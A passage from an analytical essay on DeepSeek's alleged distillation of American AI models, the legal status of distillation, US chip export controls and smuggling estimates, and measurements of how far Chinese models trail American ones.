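| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Programming, tool use, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |

Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, although it accounted for less than 1% of the total. Interconnects judged DeepSeek's use too small to have more than a negligible effect on its next model, and guessed that a small team had done it without much of the company knowing. That may be slightly too dismissive. If DeepSeek's exchanges were 10,000 to 25,000 tokens long, the range Interconnects assumed for the other two laboratories, it collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens. The 800,000 examples used to train the small Qwen models came to about 4.3 billion. But much of DeepSeek's traffic was grading and rewording, which doesn't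 teach a student model to solve problems.

Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but this is much stronger evidence than anyone offered in January 2025. However, the evidence concerns Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's, and Anthropic gave no dates that would connect the exchanges with R1.

In a memo of 23 April 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and argued that models built this way would be unreliable, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

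On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies wrote that this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly warns against reading that as an accusation that Beijing directed it.

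The agencies said that DeepSeek's campaign had contributed to the training of both R1 and V3. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the models DeepSeek allegedly used: four versions of Claude starting with 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and several variants of GPT-4. Only the GPT-4 variants were available when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Claude 3.7 came out a month later, and the rest came out after that. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek issued during 2025. For the original models, the list supports at most the older allegation that DeepSeek trained on OpenAI's outputs.

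The same problem applies to the agencies' objection that the $5.6 million figure "is misleading" without the cost of distilled data. The figure dates from December 2024, so only data that DeepSeek had collected by then could count. That data need not have cost much. At o1-preview's price of $60 per million output tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would cost about $260,000, less than 5% of the $5.6 million. The omission is large only if "true cost" includes what OpenAI spent developing the model that produced the data, and no company counts that kind of expense as part of a training run.

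### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the September advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

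The Americans agree that distillation can be legitimate. Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method", and leading laboratories routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Kratsios wrote in July that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation and that he objected to large-scale, covert copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The dispute is therefore about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

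A customer who breaks such terms breaches a contract, which gives the company grounds to close the account or sue. Theft of intellectual property is harder to prove. The Institute for Law & AI argues that American trade-secret law does not seem to cover mass distillation, because the distiller receives the same kind of output as any legitimate user. The Institute thinks the case would be different if distillers could obtain complete hidden reasoning, but sees no evidence that they have. OpenAI's claim about extracted reasoning therefore matters legally as well as technically. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* says copyright may not help either. American AI companies are also in an awkward position to make a copyright argument, since authors and publishers are suing them for training on copyrighted work without permission.

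Enforcement has also been selective. Interconnects notes that the ban on competitive use is years old and that academics and small American developers once worried a great deal about it, but no company ever acted against them.

### How much does distillation explain?

The US official who described the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources are anonymous, and each side has an obvious interest in its answer.

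Interconnects, whose author trains open models, takes a middle position. It estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3, an open American model, used about 20 billion tokens of supervised data. Interconnected, a technology blog, adds that some Chinese laboratories want such data because the local companies that sell training data are poor, and one team that tried them found the quality unreliable.

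But using another model's answers to improve a student model is a research problem in itself, and the wrong teacher can make the student worse. Distillation also can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, where a model has to learn from its own attempts, as R1 did. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute in that stage. Interconnects therefore doubts that distillation was crucial even for the two heavy users.

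That seems more plausible than Washington's view, at least for DeepSeek, whose methods are public and whose known use of Claude was small. The question is more open for the other companies. Training the same model with and without the American outputs would settle the question, but only the companies that hold the data can do this.

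## What R1 meant for chip export controls and the US–China gap

Many people took R1 as proof that the export controls had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion on 29 January 2025, two days after the sell-off, in the essay that also called V3's cost normal. His argument for the controls has four premises:

1. When training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on stronger models, because more capable AI is worth so much to them.
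2. AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips, most likely in 2026 or 2027.
3. American companies will have those chips, and only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting as many.
4. If only the US and its allies have such AI, they may turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI. If China has it too, China could put more of its talent and money into military uses.

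Amodei concluded that getting more out of each chip is no reason to sell China more chips. If his premises hold, he is right, because China then loses more with each chip withheld. The fourth premise drew the most hostile replies. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* described the choice he offered as one between all-powerful American-owned AI and all-powerful Chinese-owned AI.

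### DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips

Amodei also had to explain how a company under export controls had trained R1. He cited a SemiAnalysis report, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American AI companies had only two to three times as many. On this reading, DeepSeek did well because it had plenty of chips, and the controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of them out of China.

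Amodei also took the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, arguing that without them DeepSeek would have had nothing but H100s. DeepSeek had probably received its H800s before the 2023 ban, and the H20 was still legal. Any H100s must have been smuggled, though Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied fully with the controls.

That inference is weak. The H800 calculates nearly as fast as the H100, so the early controls changed which chip DeepSeek bought more than how much compute it had. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not substantially more limited than those of American companies. By his account, then, the controls had done little to hold DeepSeek back by January 2025, and his argument for them depended on their later effects. He wanted the H20 banned too, and expected the difference in computing power to grow with the next generation of chips.

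### Efficiency helps leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, had already modelled two effects of cheaper training on a race like this. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more companies can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that every company gets a better model for the same money.

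Amodei illustrates both with invented numbers. In his example, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the company with $10 million reaches 60%, matching its rival's old model, but the company with $100 million reaches 80% if the pattern continues.

A simple formula gives the delay. If the leader uses *r* times as much compute as the follower, and efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year for both, then

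lag in years = log *r* / log *g*

If efficiency improves fourfold each year, as Amodei estimates, a leader with four times the follower's compute is a year ahead, and each further doubling of the compute ratio *r* adds six months. The lag is shorter if the follower's compute is also growing. Export controls raise *r*, so they can delay Chinese companies but can't permanently keep any particular ability from them. The value of a delay depends on Amodei's fourth premise.

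The formula assumes that both sides have the same methods. DeepSeek published its methods, which favours the leaders, because American companies could use them on larger clusters while keeping most of their own methods secret. But Pilz and colleagues point out that followers catch up when a task has a performance ceiling, or when a leader releases its model's parameters.

### The case against the controls

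Critics of the controls say scarcity made DeepSeek efficient. The H800's slow links gave DeepSeek's engineers a reason to overlap communication with computation, and a company with unlimited H100s might not have bothered. Amodei denied that the controls were the main cause and credited talented engineers. V3's mixture-of-experts design gives his view some support, because slow links make such a design harder to use. However, a general shortage of chips could still have pushed DeepSeek towards it.

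Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip*, two months before R1, that hardware limits don't last. They examined Hunyuan-Large, a model the Chinese company Tencent had just released after training it on H20s, which were legal at the time. Tencent used a mixture of experts, 16-bit arithmetic and DeepSpeed, a free Microsoft library that splits a model across many chips. The H20's memory also helped, at 96 gigabytes against 80 for the usual H100. In their account, the US government sets a limit, Nvidia designs a chip just below it, Chinese engineers make up the difference with software, and the cycle starts again.

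The history of the H800 and H20 fits this account well, but Gupta and colleagues credit the H20 with three-quarters of the H100's performance, when its computing speed is only about a seventh of the H100's. Tencent could train on H20s, but it needed many more of them or much more time. Hunyuan-Large beat other open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1, which were weaker than the best closed models. The software tricks also work on unrestricted chips.

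The third objection, whose best-known advocate is Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is that controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. According to Rhodium Group's December 2026 analysis, *Recursive Self-Denial*, Huang's side argues that tighter controls make China self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute.

Forecasts of Chinese chip production differ widely. An unnamed source quoted by Brussels Report said that US officials expected Huawei to be able to make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output would equal only 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or 1–2% of American production. Even if one B300 did the work of eight Ascends, two million Ascends would equal 250,000 B300s, still above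 that range. Conditions in late 2026 favour the lower forecast. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC, China's top chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also complained about the controls before R1 came out, saying in a July 2024 interview that money had never been the company's problem but bans on advanced chips were. This is good evidence that the controls hurt, since he was describing his own company's limits. It also fits poorly with Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was hardly short of chips. Both sides can cite the statement, because a shortage can hold a company back while also making it more efficient.

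The best-known advocates on each side have money at stake. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it gains if Chinese companies lack chips. Nvidia loses revenue if Washington stops its sales to China. It supplied 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues quote.

### Could anyone hide a million chips?

Amodei's third premise depends on enforcement. He wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is hard, and that a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle.

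In *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article of 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) conclude that smuggling has exceeded the lower of those sums. They estimate that the smuggling visible in public trade statistics was worth at least $11 billion in 2026, and say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from a mismatch in customs records. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore appears as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. The customs category includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell, so Nanos and colleagues identify AI hardware by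 price. Shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which is consistent with the price of a server with eight AI chips.

These figures convert to chips roughly as follows. The power needs include the server and cooling and are approximate.

| Starting figure | Assumption | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $11 billion | $350,000–450,000 a server, eight chips each | 200,000–250,000 |
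| 1.5 gigawatts | 2 kilowatts for each newer Blackwell chip | 750,000 |
| 1.5 gigawatts | 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 | 1.1 million |

The dollar figure covers one year of public statistics, while the power figure covers all the restricted chips SemiAnalysis thinks have reached China and draws on private sources. If ordinary servers made up half of the $11 billion, the estimate in the first row would fall to between 100,000 and 125,000 chips. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind these estimates and advertises it in the article.

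Court cases confirm the routes but involve much smaller sums. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips, describes an indictment that led to the arrest of the owner of a California server company on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork.

If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, Amodei was too confident that a $10 billion trade would be hard to hide, and the million chips he mentioned are within reach. Yet the trade was not very well hidden, since analysts found it in published statistics. The larger problem seems to have been that officials did not act. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department.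 Commerce added Megaspeed to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad without smuggling. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute, and a projection by the Institute for Progress, made before the latest rules, that this rented compute would equal one million H100s at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. Together these imply that Chinese firms would have over three million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2026. The controls have therefore not kept Chinese companies below "millions of chips", at least counting in H100s, but they have left American companies with several times as much compute.

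### What Washington did after R1

In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively banned sales of the H20 to China by requiring a license, then reversed course in July. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, loosened the rules for a much better chip, Nvidia's H200. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* explains that BIS began deciding license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Amodei compared the policy to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*.

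Beijing then limited the sales itself by urging companies to use Chinese chips and withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia later stopped shipping the H200 to China. This is a problem for Huang's argument, because China can't become dependent on chips that its government blocks.

In October 2026 the US government made public a Department of Homeland Security order that requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The order doesn't apply to private companies or individuals, and it doesn't address chip sales.

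The most important change for chips came in November, when BIS restricted rented compute. BIS published the rule on 19 November, and it took effect that day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". It also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-headquartered buyers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

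An H100 or H800 counts as about 15,800 of those units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. The 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 would far exceed it, but the 512 H800s used to train R1 would fall below it if the data centre had no other Chinese customers. The rule would therefore hinder the pretraining of a model like V3 much more than the smaller reinforcement learning run that turned V3 into R1.

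Officials seldom gave R1 as the reason for these measures. BIS (2026) said the November rule was needed to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round existing controls, and did not mention DeepSeek. The source in Brussels Report said that Huawei's expected output had made the H200 decision more urgent. Several US states restricted DeepSeek soon after R1, but Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes bans on using it on government devices and networks, not limits on chips. DeepSeek mattered more as an argument in Congress. In late January 2025 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited it when they asked the White House to consider restricting the H20.

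### How much compute the controls could deny

Rhodium Group estimated how many times more compute the US would have than Chinese firms under two policies. Under the first, Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. Under the second, it enforces strict limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
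|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American providers | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Strict enforcement | 12× | 17× | 5× |

For either level of Chinese production, strict enforcement leaves the US further ahead. But Huang argues that enforcement itself raises Chinese production. If he is right, the fair comparison for 2030 is between rentals with weak production and enforcement with strong production, and the American lead is 5× in both. Strict controls would then have widened the lead in 2027 but not in 2030. So the dispute is largely about timing. The early lead could justify stronger Chinese production later if Amodei is right that the decisive years are 2026 and 2027, but probably not if AI's effects build up slowly.

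### How far behind are Chinese models?

Amodei judged that V3 performed nearly as well as American models 7 to 10 months older. R1 seemed to narrow the gap, since it came out only about four months after o1-preview and matched o1 in mathematics. He expected the gap to stay narrow only until companies spent much more on reinforcement learning.

Later measurements fit that prediction. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about 8 months behind the best public American models. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of 3 to 6 months.

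Like Ho and colleagues, CAISI estimates an ability *θᵢ* for each model *i* and a difficulty *δⱼ* for each task *j*. The chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

CAISI fits these numbers to all the results, then looks for when American models first reached the same ability. V4 came out level with GPT-5, which was 8 months old. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, V4 looked level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only 2 months old. Some of CAISI's scores show why the answers differ:

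| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

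All three models score near the maximum in mathematics, so the test barely distinguishes them. Scores on well-known public tests can also be inflated, either because developers deliberately prepared for them or because the questions appeared in training data. V4 does much worse on PortBench, which is not public, and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions are only partly public.

CAISI's estimate also depends on how it chose and weighted its tests. It gives five subject areas equal weight. Hacking and abstract reasoning have one test each, and PortBench is half of the programming score, so these three tests, the last in the table, carry half of the total weight. CAISI built PortBench and the hacking test itself, outsiders can't check PortBench, and V4's hacking score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. CAISI did commit to its tests before seeing the results, which can't be assumed of a developer's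 own selection. Eight months seems the better estimate of the gap in general ability, though DeepSeek's figure may be closer for mathematics and science questions.

DeepSeek is also no longer the obvious company to measure. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) shows Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leading the open-weight models on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Open-weight rankings leave out Chinese models whose developers keep the weights private. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that after the November rule, Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

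A lag of about eight months is shorter than the difference in compute would suggest. Rhodium Group estimates that, without stricter enforcement, the United States would have six times as much compute as China in 2027. If efficiency improves fourfold each year, that advantage would mean a lag of more than 15 months. The calculation is crude, because national totals include chips that serve customers, and Chinese companies' compute has been growing. Chinese companies can also learn from published research and distill American models, which lets them benefit from compute they don't have.
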